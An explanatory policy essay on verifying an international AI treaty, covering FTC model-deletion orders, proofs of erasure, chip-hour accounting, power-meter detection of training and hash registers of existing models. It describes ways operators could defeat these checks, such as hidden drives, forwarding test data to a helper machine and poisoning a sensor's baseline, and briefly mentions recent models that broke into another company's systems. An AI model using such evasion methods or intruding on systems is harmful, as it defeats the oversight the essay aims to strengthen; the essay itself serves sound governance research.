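The hardest case for inspectors is a model held by a few unknown people. The developer may not know about the theft and may go on filing honest reports about its own copy. If police seize a drive holding the stolen weights, they can't tell whether the thief made another copy. A treaty could require a developer that suspects a theft to report it quickly and to give other parties the means to recognise the model. Companies won't be eager to do this. For example, Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, says it first heard of the incident on 2 November, almost four weeks after Fireworks found the first breach. A treaty could also ban possession of stolen weights, but enforcing the ban would depend largely on informers, intelligence services and mistakes by the thieves.

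Looking for a model's holders has little point once the model is public. Negotiators have to assume that every government has a copy, including those that never signed the treaty. The treaty could still restrict parties' large-scale use of the model, such as offering it to millions of users or training it further on thousands of chips. It could also forbid parties to publish more capable models. Inspectors would notice a breach of that rule far more easily than they would find a hidden copy, because a company has to publish weights openly for the public to find them.

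## Orders to delete a model, and what deletion can prove

If a developer still has the only copies of a model, a treaty could require it to delete them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, already orders companies to do this. It began in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected Facebook users' data, to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a law firm newsletter named after the remedy, lists four more such settlements by January 2024.

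### What companies had to destroy, and how they proved it

In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, over allegations that it had used customers' photos to train facial recognition without their express consent. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to destroy, within 90 days, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. Taken literally, this covers a model that started from the old weights and was then trained for years on lawful photos.

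The company had to prove the deletion with a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. It didn't have to list the models, say how many copies it had made or let anyone watch the deletion. It could keep material that another law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, if it described what it was keeping. To check compliance, the FTC could demand records on ten days' notice, interview employees who agreed, and send staff posing as customers. The order did not provide for a search of the company's servers.

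Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, had to file a compliance report after a year. The FTC agreed to make the report public at the request of the World Privacy Forum, a privacy group, which described the decision in *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Paravision answered the order's section on deletion with one sentence, saying it had submitted its sworn statements on time. The report therefore shows only that a company swore it had destroyed its algorithms, although Mintz concludes that it demonstrates that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms.

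Paravision was probably telling the truth, since it had little reason to lie. It had closed the app in September 2020, and it says it trained the products it now sells on other images. *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2021) gives the FTC's aim as depriving wrongdoers of technology they had built by collecting people's images unlawfully. The FTC wasn't trying to establish that no copy existed anywhere. To profit from a forbidden model, a company needs employees who will keep quiet as well as customers, whereas a government can hide a dangerous model without customers and is unlikely to be prosecuted for perjury.

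The next such order was against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. A court approved their settlement in March 2022, according to the FTC. They had to destroy any models built on the data and swear that they had done so. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that nobody had identified any such models, and the FTC had not alleged that there were any. The order may therefore have covered no models at all, and a company could truthfully swear that none remained whether it had destroyed its models or never had any.

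Rite Aid's order did more about copies outside the company. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters in hundreds of stores, and the FTC alleged that the system flagged innocent customers. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid 45 days to destroy the photos, the videos and any models derived from them, and again required a sworn statement. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify the third parties that had received any of this material, instruct them to delete it and demand written confirmation. The order set no deadline for the recipients to reply. Rite Aid also didn't have to contact government entities, so the police could keep any copies it had given them.

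The FTC has since become less keen on deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given user photos to Clarifai, a maker of facial recognition software, in 2014. The settlement bars OkCupid from misrepresenting how it handles personal data, according to the FTC, but doesn't require anyone to delete anything. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

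Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified to the agency that it had deleted 3 million photos. Clarifai also told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them. It did not tell Reuters how many models there had been or how long they had been in use.

### Proving that one server is empty

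Cryptography can provide better evidence of deletion than an oath, at least for a single machine. Perito and Tsudik proposed proof of erasure in 2010 for small embedded devices, such as sensors, that might contain malicious software. The owner of an infected device can't trust it to wipe itself, because the malicious software could falsely report that it had. In a proof of erasure, the device must fill its memory with new data and demonstrate that it holds all of it.

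An inspector could use the same method on a server that had held a model:

1. The inspector disconnects the server from every machine except the inspector's own.
2. The inspector sends enough random data to fill all the server's memory and drives.
3. The inspector then sends a short random key.
4. The server uses the key and all the data it has stored to calculate a checksum, and sends back the result.
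5. The inspector does the same calculation and checks that the two results match.

The key has to arrive after all the data. A computer can calculate a checksum piece by piece, so a server that already had the key could process each piece of data as it arrived, discard it and keep the old file. Without the key, the server can't start the calculation and has to store all the data until the key arrives.

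The data has to be random so that the server can't compress it to make room. If a server keeps S bits of an old file, it will be missing S bits of the random data. To get the checksum right, it has to guess either the missing bits or the checksum itself. A model is trillions of bits long, but even if only 100 bits are missing, the chance of guessing a 256-bit checksum correctly is less than one in 10³⁰.

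Suppose a server has 0.6 terabytes of memory on its AI chips, 2 terabytes of ordinary memory and 30 terabytes on flash drives, or 32.6 terabytes in total. At 10 gigabytes per second, sending the random data takes about 54 minutes, and the server takes about as long to read it back for the checksum. If the operator keeps a 1-terabyte model, only 31.6 terabytes of the random data will fit, and the server will fail the test. If the server passes, the inspector knows that the old model is gone from those 32.6 terabytes. The program that runs the test also needs some space, but far too little to hide a model.

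### Hidden drives and outside help

This conclusion depends on knowing how much storage the server has. If the operator has added a 2-terabyte drive that the inspector doesn't know about, the server can pass with the model intact.

Even a declared flash drive can have hidden space, because it contains spare cells that replace worn-out ones and that the rest of the computer can't address. If the spare cells amount to 7% of the 30 terabytes, they could hold two copies of the model. When a computer overwrites a file on a flash drive, the drive usually writes the new data elsewhere and clears the old cells later. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) calls reading every physical block of the drive the most reliable check that data is gone, but far too slow and expensive to recommend in practice. For a treaty, shredding the drives might be easier.

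The server must also have no outside help. If it has a hidden connection, it can forward the random data to a second machine, which stores the data and calculates the checksum while the model stays on the server. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that research on memory erasure commonly assumes that no such helper exists. It is easier to isolate a sensor on a workbench than a server built to exchange data with thousands of others. An inspector would probably have to unplug every cable and shield the server from radio signals.

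Sending tens of terabytes to every server is slow, so an inspector might prefer to send a short seed that the server expands into a large block of random-looking data. But a dishonest server could keep only the seed and recalculate parts of the block as needed. Protocols called proofs of space make this recalculation take a lot of computation. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) says they could in theory be used to erase memory, but that their guarantees are too loose. A device needs memory that grows in proportion to m × log(m) to prove that it has stored m units of data.

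As a rough example, suppose a server has room for a trillion 32-byte blocks. Ignoring the constant factor that the formula leaves out, the proof would guarantee only that the server had overwritten about one thirty-fifth of its storage, or a little under 1 terabyte. The other 31 terabytes could still contain the model. This matters less for the proofs' original purpose, which is to show that someone has set aside a large amount of space.

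Nvidia's AI chips already erase their own memory in normal use. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines how they do this in confidential computing mode, which keeps data encrypted in use and attests to what software is running. When the chip frees some memory, its driver issues cryptographically signed commands to overwrite it, and a dedicated security engine carries them out. The signatures prevent other software on the machine from tampering with the commands. Overwriting the memory helps protect one customer's data from the next customer to use the chip. It doesn't prove to an inspector that the whole server is empty, and the chip's memory is only a small part of the storage where a model could be.

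### From one server to every copy

Proof of erasure can at best show that one machine didn't have the model at the time of the test, but verifying a treaty requires showing that no machine anywhere has it.

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers like the one above. Testing them one after another would take about 75 days. The company could keep the model by moving it to a server that had not yet been tested, then copying it back to one that had passed. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test all the servers at once, or keep each one disconnected until they had tested the last one.

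The test also wipes everything the company is allowed to keep, such as customer records, operating systems and permitted models. The company would have to store these files elsewhere and reload them afterwards, and inspectors would have to make sure the forbidden model wasn't among them. This is difficult because an encrypted model looks much like any other encrypted backup.

Even if all 1,000 servers pass, the company may have another server that it never declared, or an employee may have a portable drive at home. Inspectors had the same problem with North Korea's plutonium. They could check what was on the list, but they could not easily tell whether the list was complete. Some researchers have designed certificates of deletion that rely on quantum states, which nobody can copy, but companies store today's model weights as ordinary, copyable data.

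### Dismantling a warhead

When technicians dismantle a nuclear warhead, they recover its plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can measure it and put it in a sealed store, or watch a plant convert it into something less dangerous. Under a 1993 agreement with the United States, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme to make fuel for American power stations, and the deliveries ended in 2013. None of that uranium could still be in a Russian bomb, and if it was enriched to 90%, it amounted to 18,000 significant quantities.

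Inspectors may be able to account for a warhead's material without seeing the warhead. South Africa had dismantled its six bombs before inspections began, and the IAEA could still match the recovered uranium against production records. If a government deleted a model before inspectors arrived, they would find a drive that might be blank or full of random data, and nothing on it would distinguish it from a drive that had never held the model. Records of the training run might show that the model had existed, but inspectors couldn't use them to set an upper limit on the number of copies.

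Warheads have a completeness problem too. Inspectors who confirm that a state has dismantled 500 warheads still don't know whether it has hidden another 50. But each warhead contains several kilograms of nuclear material that the state had to produce, so inspectors can estimate how much it made and compare that with the amount accounted for. They have no similar estimate for copies of a file.

Barnett cites the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. This is good evidence that rivals can accept inspectors. But those treaties limited missiles and bombers, which are large objects that inspectors could count, and inspectors with access to every data centre still could not count the copies of a model.

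### When deletion is still worth checking

Barnett argues for stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them, and a central reason is that deletion is hard to verify. A government that had deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it to others. Its rivals would want to check that nobody was running the model, so inspectors would have to look for forbidden kinds of work on even small clusters or verify that the chips ran only approved models.

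Barnett argues that the existence of such a model alone should at least lead to monitoring of what its developer runs and surveillance to catch anyone smuggling the weights out. Even this might fail, because someone could have copied the weights before the surveillance began. The definition of a dangerous model is also broad, covering models that could do catastrophic harm themselves, models that could substantially help develop one that would, and models that someone could modify to do either.

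A government that doubts that its rival has deleted a model has a reason to keep its own copy, so an agreement to delete could leave both sides still holding the model and suspecting each other.

But prevention requires governments to know in advance which training runs will produce dangerous models, and Barnett accepts that nobody currently knows what an AI system will be able to do before it is trained. *The Closing Window* therefore proposes setting limits early and conservatively. A developer may still train a dangerous model by accident, and governments would then want it deleted even if they couldn't fully verify the deletion.

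Inspectors can verify deletion much more convincingly if the developer has confined every copy to known machines from the start. They would then have a complete list of places to check, and proof of deletion on every machine would support the claim that the whole model had been deleted. That claim would still depend on no copy having left those machines, and Barnett's warning about side channels would still apply.

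Deletion can also reduce the risk of theft even if nobody can prove that it was complete. Suppose 20 organisations hold a model, and each has a 2% chance per year of having the weights stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 33%. If 18 of the organisations actually delete their copies, the chance falls to 4%. WHO similarly reduced the number of laboratories holding smallpox, largely on trust, and this probably made the world safer even though some vials were forgotten in Maryland.

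Deletion also achieves more when the model is harder to train again. If the original run took 100,000 chips, a government that has honestly deleted the weights can't get them back without another large and fairly visible run. This protection weakens as training methods improve. At the rates of improvement Barnett cites, it would take between 13 months and a little over four years before a run of the same length needed only 1,000 chips. A treaty that also restricted research into more efficient training, as Barnett's plan does, would lengthen that period.

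## Counting chip time instead of weights

Retraining a deleted frontier model takes thousands of AI chips. Nobody can copy a chip, and each one can do only so much work in a month. Researchers have therefore proposed compute accounting, in which inspectors account for what chips do, since they can't account for weights.

A convenient unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip for one hour, whether it is busy or idle. Over any period, a data centre's chip-hours have to add up:

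chips × hours = declared training + declared inference + other declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder

A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 700,000 of those chip-hours were used, at most 20,000 were available for anything else. As Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator aims to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

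The remainder corresponds to MUF in a nuclear balance, but inspectors can't check it in the same way. They can measure the plutonium in the store at the end of the year, whereas an unused chip-hour leaves nothing to measure. Inspectors can count the chips whenever they visit, but they need records or sensor readings from March to find out what the chips did then.

Cloud companies already keep some of these records, because they bill customers by the chip-hour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing them with a simple formula:

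computation = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. The cloud company would add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours it billed. Customers could split their work among several companies, so the companies would have to share information. These records could help a government catch customers who evade a limit. They are much weaker evidence for a foreign government, which may suspect that the cloud company is helping to cheat.

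### Shavit's design

Much of the later work builds on Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from 2022. Shavit's system is meant to work even against a government that employs skilled hackers. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the piece of the model's weights in its memory. The software stores a hash of the copy, which is a short code that identifies it without revealing the weights.
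2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and the checkpoints.
3. Governments maintain a directory of who owns each advanced chip, starting at the factory.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator has to produce a transcript of a run that leads to those weights.

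The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load an innocent model just before each copy.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a hash from the forbidden run, and p is the chance of detection they want, then for a run spread over a year

inspections per year = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. Running at full speed, 32 of these chips could reach the limit in a year. If each chip records a hash every ten days on average, about 95% of the 32 would have at least one from any given 30-day period, so q, the share of the operator's chips holding such a hash, is about 0.03%. Inspectors would have to examine about 7,600 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. For a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would occupy about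 4,000 chips, Shavit calculates that 60 would be enough. These figures apply to operators who reach at least twice the limit, since a hash recorded before the limit is passed doesn't show a violation.

This resembles opening a sample of plutonium cans. One incriminating hash can expose a run, no matter how small its share of the data centre's work. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could detect runs of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide.

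But the design depends on the chips recording their own activity accurately. It also needs a way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable method for this and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt at first.

### Declarations, known data centres and hidden ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a broader framework. It builds on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations and sets out three main tasks for inspectors. They have to check that operators' declarations are accurate and the declared work is allowed, that known data centres have no large unexplained use, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so doing two very well helps little if the third is poor. A cheat could also combine a little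 hidden work in known data centres with a few unlisted chips.

The framework covers work that takes thousands of chips several months. Baker and colleagues chose to count computation because it depends on relatively specialised equipment that takes up a lot of space. Training data and algorithms fit on a small drive, and companies use similar data for smaller models. Electricity needs large power stations, but it has many other uses, and tracing a station's output to every user is hard. Inspectors who tried to account for all the electricity would have to intrude on many activities unrelated to AI.

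Inspectors would look for hidden data centres by following chips from the factory. Satellites might miss a data centre underground or inside an ordinary-looking building, and Scher and Thiergart add that better distributed training methods may let many small sites work together as one. Factories are easier to watch because there are few of them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen worldwide could make chips precisely enough for efficient AI training. Chips sold before monitoring begins are harder to trace, and Shavit warned that governments might be unable to find some of them. The accounts would then omit those chips.

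*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a hardware inventory report for the opening count. Companies would confidentially list the equipment in each data centre: AI chips, ordinary processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. The report would be the AI version of the physical inventory listing that nuclear sites send the IAEA, which itemises their material by type, quantity, location and form.

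Only the AI chips enter the balance, but the other items would help inspectors check it. A site that declares 30,000 chips but has cooling for 50,000 would need to explain the difference. Inspectors could also use the storage figures to work out how much space a proof of erasure has to fill. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand such reports.

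### Re-running part of the work

Inspectors need to check that a declared training run really happened. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they can instead choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, they train from the earlier checkpoint on the declared data and see whether the result is close to the later one. The match won't be exact, because small variations in the hardware make repeated runs diverge.

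If the operator has faked 5% of the segments, re-running 59 segments chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of picking at least one fake. For a run with 1,000 segments, this takes about 6% of the original computation.

A cheater can defeat simple sampling by joining pieces of different real runs and presenting them as one. Every segment is genuine except at the few joins, which a random sample will probably miss. Inspectors therefore also need tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. They might look for sudden jumps in the weights, or check that the model has memorized the data it was just trained on, as real models tend to. Baker and colleagues collected many such tests but could not say which combination would be enough.

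For inference, inspectors would re-run a sample of users' requests. The results can match exactly if both sides fix the random choices, group the requests in the same way and use whole-number arithmetic. The operator has to save the requests, which may include medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them costs around 0.01% as much as running the model, so privacy is the main difficulty. They propose running the checks on a trusted cluster, a small group of isolated computers that both sides help to secure and that releases little more than a verdict.

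An operator can also exaggerate how much computation legitimate work required. It might declare the same job twice, or submit a program full of useless steps that it never ran. The result would be genuine, but some of the chip-hours attributed to it would have gone to something else. Inspectors can search for duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect padded programs to be harder to catch.

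### A remainder of 5%

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. If a data centre has 100,000 of them and achieves 40% utilisation, its output in a year is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

If inspectors can explain 95% of the chip-hours, the other 5% would be enough for about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty might ban undeclared training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is between the totals used to train the language models GPT-3 (2020) and PaLM (2022). The unexplained chip-hours could then include a run about sixty times the limit.

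To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to get the remainder below 0.08%. That is equivalent to 79 of the 100,000 chips working all year, or the whole data centre working for seven hours.

| H100s | Output in a year at 40% utilisation | What a 5% remainder could do | Remainder that would rule out 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.8% |
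| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.08% |
| 1 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.008% |

A 5% remainder would be good enough for a site with 1,000 chips, but a country may have hundreds of such sites. Dividing chips among more buildings doesn't make the accounting any easier, because the total number that could work together is what matters.

Measurement error makes the target even stricter. Meeting the alarm standard from the plutonium example (a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection) at the 100,000-chip site would require a measurement error with a standard deviation of about 0.024%. By comparison, the IAEA's benchmark for an enrichment plant is 0.2%.

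Utilisation alone can cause a much larger error. Suppose the operator declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and says it took about 350 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If it had secretly reached 50%, the run would have needed only about 280 million. The other 70 million chip-hours would be 8% of the data centre's year, enough for about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 50% utilisation. Every chip would have been busy throughout, and the declared model would pass every test.

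Inspectors could credit the run with only the time a very efficient operator would have needed. But an honest operator that achieved 40% utilisation would then have 70 million chip-hours it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators become more efficient, with compensation if necessary. They also recommend more precise estimates of the utilisation each kind of program can achieve, though it ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the program and hardware.

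### What power meters can measure

Inspectors could avoid some of these estimates by measuring the chips directly. A power meter outside the chip doesn't rely on reports from the operator's software, and inspectors can seal it against tampering.

Power metering can detect training fairly well. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for this rhythm in simulated data. When the operator wasn't trying to hide, their method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight ways of hiding, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method in these short recordings. The best version escaped detection in up to 73%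 of them, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, varying the work this much also required 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, while it ran a small language model or sat idle, then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, some only five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A real system could require much stronger evidence before raising an alarm, since a large training run uses many chips for weeks.

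An operator could sabotage this method by secretly training during the first recording. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of honest recording stopped the sensor from detecting training that ran alongside inference. The sensor raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. It still detected ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it with a known example would have thought it was working.

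Both methods look for training at a site that has declared mainly inference. If a company openly trains models, inspectors also have to measure how much computation its chips did. Power use is a poor measure of this because the energy per operation depends on the values being computed, their number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this allows. If cooling and other overheads are fixed, the energy limit is

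hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose a declared operation could plausibly take 1 to 1.5 units of energy, and a hidden one as little as 0.5. An operator that uses 1 unit per declared operation can hide one operation for each one it declares, and the meter reading will still look normal.

The team measured these ranges on Nvidia A100s, an older chip. In the worst case, the meter readings were consistent with hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's maximum output in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. One actual schedule hid at least 41%. With the tightest restrictions, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the upper bound on hidden work fell to 5.9%. If the same percentage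 applied to 100,000 H100s, hidden work could reach about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, nearly 190 times the 10²⁴ limit. The 5.9% result also assumes that the declared work took place.

Network sensors called taps could provide more detail by recording a random sample of the data passing between chips, which could be compared with the declared work. To make all the data visible, engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the system, and operators would have to leave the data unencrypted or hand over the keys.

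Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler approach for data centres that only do inference. Operators would put the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A slow connection can carry text, but it can't efficiently carry the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would then have to check some cables and switches, without learning what any program does.

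### What exists in late 2026

Operators use a few parts of this system commercially, and researchers have tested others on a small scale. Most of the parts that would have to withstand a determined government are still proposals.

| Part | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chip-hours | In commercial use for billing | Inspectors need measurements that the operator doesn't control |
| Counting chips on site | Could begin immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart | Governments would have to let inspectors in, and Krawec notes that no central body exists to collect reports |
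| Re-running training segments | Tested in limited experiments | Nobody has proved that the tests catch every kind of fake |
| Recognising training from power use | Kimpson tested one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated a whole site | No test at a real site with many chips |
| Measuring the amount of computation from power use | Kimpson and colleagues measured it on A100s | Far too imprecise for a low limit |
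| Confidential computing | Available on some AI chips, with a British government pilot for safety tests | Baker and colleagues doubt that it would withstand a state's hackers |
| Tamper-resistant recording inside chips | Proposed | The necessary software doesn't yet exist |
| Network taps and trusted clusters | Proposed | Both sides have to trust equipment that could be used for spying |

Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to rely on people as well as equipment. A large secret run needs engineers, managers and data centre staff, any of whom might report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. Interviews and whistleblower protection could begin sooner than most technical measures. But a government could choose loyal staff, and automation may reduce the number it needs.

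### Large runs, small runs and old models

Compute accounting can provide good evidence that nobody has done a very large undeclared training run, if inspectors know where nearly all the chips are. At the data centre with 100,000 H100s, a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take up about 80% of the year's chip-hours, which is too much to hide in a 5% remainder or with a modest lie about utilisation. Very heavy use of a forbidden model would stand out in the same way.

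Counting chip-hours would not reveal small-scale use. Eight chips running a stolen model all year would account for 0.008% of that data centre's chip-hours. A post-training run of 10²² FLOP, which might remove a model's safety guardrails, would take about 7,000 chip-hours, or 0.0008%. Both amounts are smaller than any realistic margin of error, and the operator could use a few unlisted chips elsewhere instead. Baker and colleagues accept that power sensors would probably miss such small deployments, but think that recording inside chips or at every network connection might one day reveal them.

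The balance also does not show where weights are, including those of models from before the treaty. Storing weights takes no chip time, and copying them takes almost none. Shavit acknowledged that someone who completed a forbidden run could then copy the weights without detection, and the proposal does not cover the spread of trained models.

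## Declaring the models that already exist when a treaty starts

Compute accounting begins when inspectors install their monitors, so it misses every model that developers trained earlier. The most detailed plan for dealing with those models is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to block superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty. Its members would stop training more capable models but could keep using the ones they have.

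### What the draft agreement allows

The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP. That is about 70,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or 1,000 H100s running for about three days.

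The draft treaty requires a register of chips but not of existing models. Within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, each member must find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site if it isn't already at one, and report the location, type, number and connections of the chips. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

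The 120-day deadline conflicts with the timetable in the draft's own appendix. In that timetable, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and clusters of more than 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for the smallest. The first registers would therefore omit some small clusters even if every government were honest. These clusters hold a small share of the world's chips, but each could probably run an old model.

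By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think it isn't feasible to stop people from using published weights, which is the reason for leaving old models in use. They think inspectors could still stop large-scale further training, because it needs many chips.

The number of such models has grown since. The latest detailed count, by the research group Epoch AI, runs to mid-2025 and lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 22 that might qualify. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the group projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. If the central projection is right, there are now about as many models above 10²⁶ FLOP as there were above 10²⁵ in mid-2025, and probably well over 100 above 10²⁴.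 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

The practical argument is weaker for the largest models. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* found in 2024 that almost half of the models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP had downloadable weights, but most of these were trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of the 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP are closed, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and their developers could switch them off if a government ordered it. Leaving these closed models in use is a political compromise, and Scher and colleagues describe their plan as an attempt to balance benefits and drawbacks.

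The compromise also depends on old models being fairly safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. They say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work. If a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, they would want controls on inference too. Negotiators would have to judge the risk again for the models of late 2026, some of which have already broken into another company's systems.

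Even if old models stay legal, inspectors need a list of them. Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP two years after the treaty starts. If inspectors find the file, the government can say it had the model all along, which would be hard to disprove. With a list from the first day, the government would have to explain why the model wasn't on it. The draft also limits post-training per run, so a developer might try to stay under the limit by splitting a large run into small ones. Inspectors can add up the runs only if they know which model each one started from.

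### Omitted models and omitted copies

A government could leave a model off the list, or it could declare the model and conceal some of the copies. Inspectors have some chance of discovering an undeclared model, because training it took a lot of computing, money and people. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. The paper on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 199 authors, and the one on Meta's Llama 3 has 559.

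Inspectors may also be able to detect a hidden model from its use. Scher and Thiergart suggest estimating how capable a country's models are from its products and the effects on its economy. If a company's service performs much better than any model it has declared, inspectors have a reason to ask which model it uses. But two of the most valuable uses of an advanced model, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect from outside.

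A hidden copy of a declared model leaves none of this evidence. At 10 gigabytes per second, one employee can copy a 1-terabyte file in 100 seconds. Copying requires no extra training, chips or staff, so the developer's records would look the same whether it had one copy or fifty. A hidden copy also behaves exactly like a declared one.

Historical evidence can therefore help inspectors check a list of models but not a list of copies. Scher and Thiergart say that to verify how a model is used, inspectors must know about every running copy and confirm that the agreed oversight applies to each. A list of copies would be pointless for published models, but developers of closed models could still declare where their copies are, since a false entry would at least be a clear violation if a witness later exposed it.

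### What the list would contain

The basic entry would be a hash of each weights file, the same kind of identifying code that chips would record in Shavit's design. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same code.

Filing a hash lets a government register a secret model without showing it to anyone. If inspectors see the file five years later, they can confirm that it is identical to the registered one and that it existed when the government filed the hash. A government can't register a model it hasn't trained yet, because calculating the hash requires the finished weights. Rivals can calculate the hashes of published models themselves.

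A matching hash doesn't prove that the file contains a working model, that the model came from the declared training run, or that there are no other copies. Inspectors would have to run the model to establish that it works, and repeat parts of its training to check where it came from. They would also need to know that the operator was running the registered file, because an operator could run one model and report the hash of another. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart propose that a secure part of the chip calculate and sign the hash of the weights in use.

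A hash that doesn't match proves even less. As with a checksum, changing a single weight is enough to defeat the test, because it changes about half of the hash's 256 bits while the model gives practically the same answers. Ordinary changes, such as saving the weights in a different file format, also change the hash.

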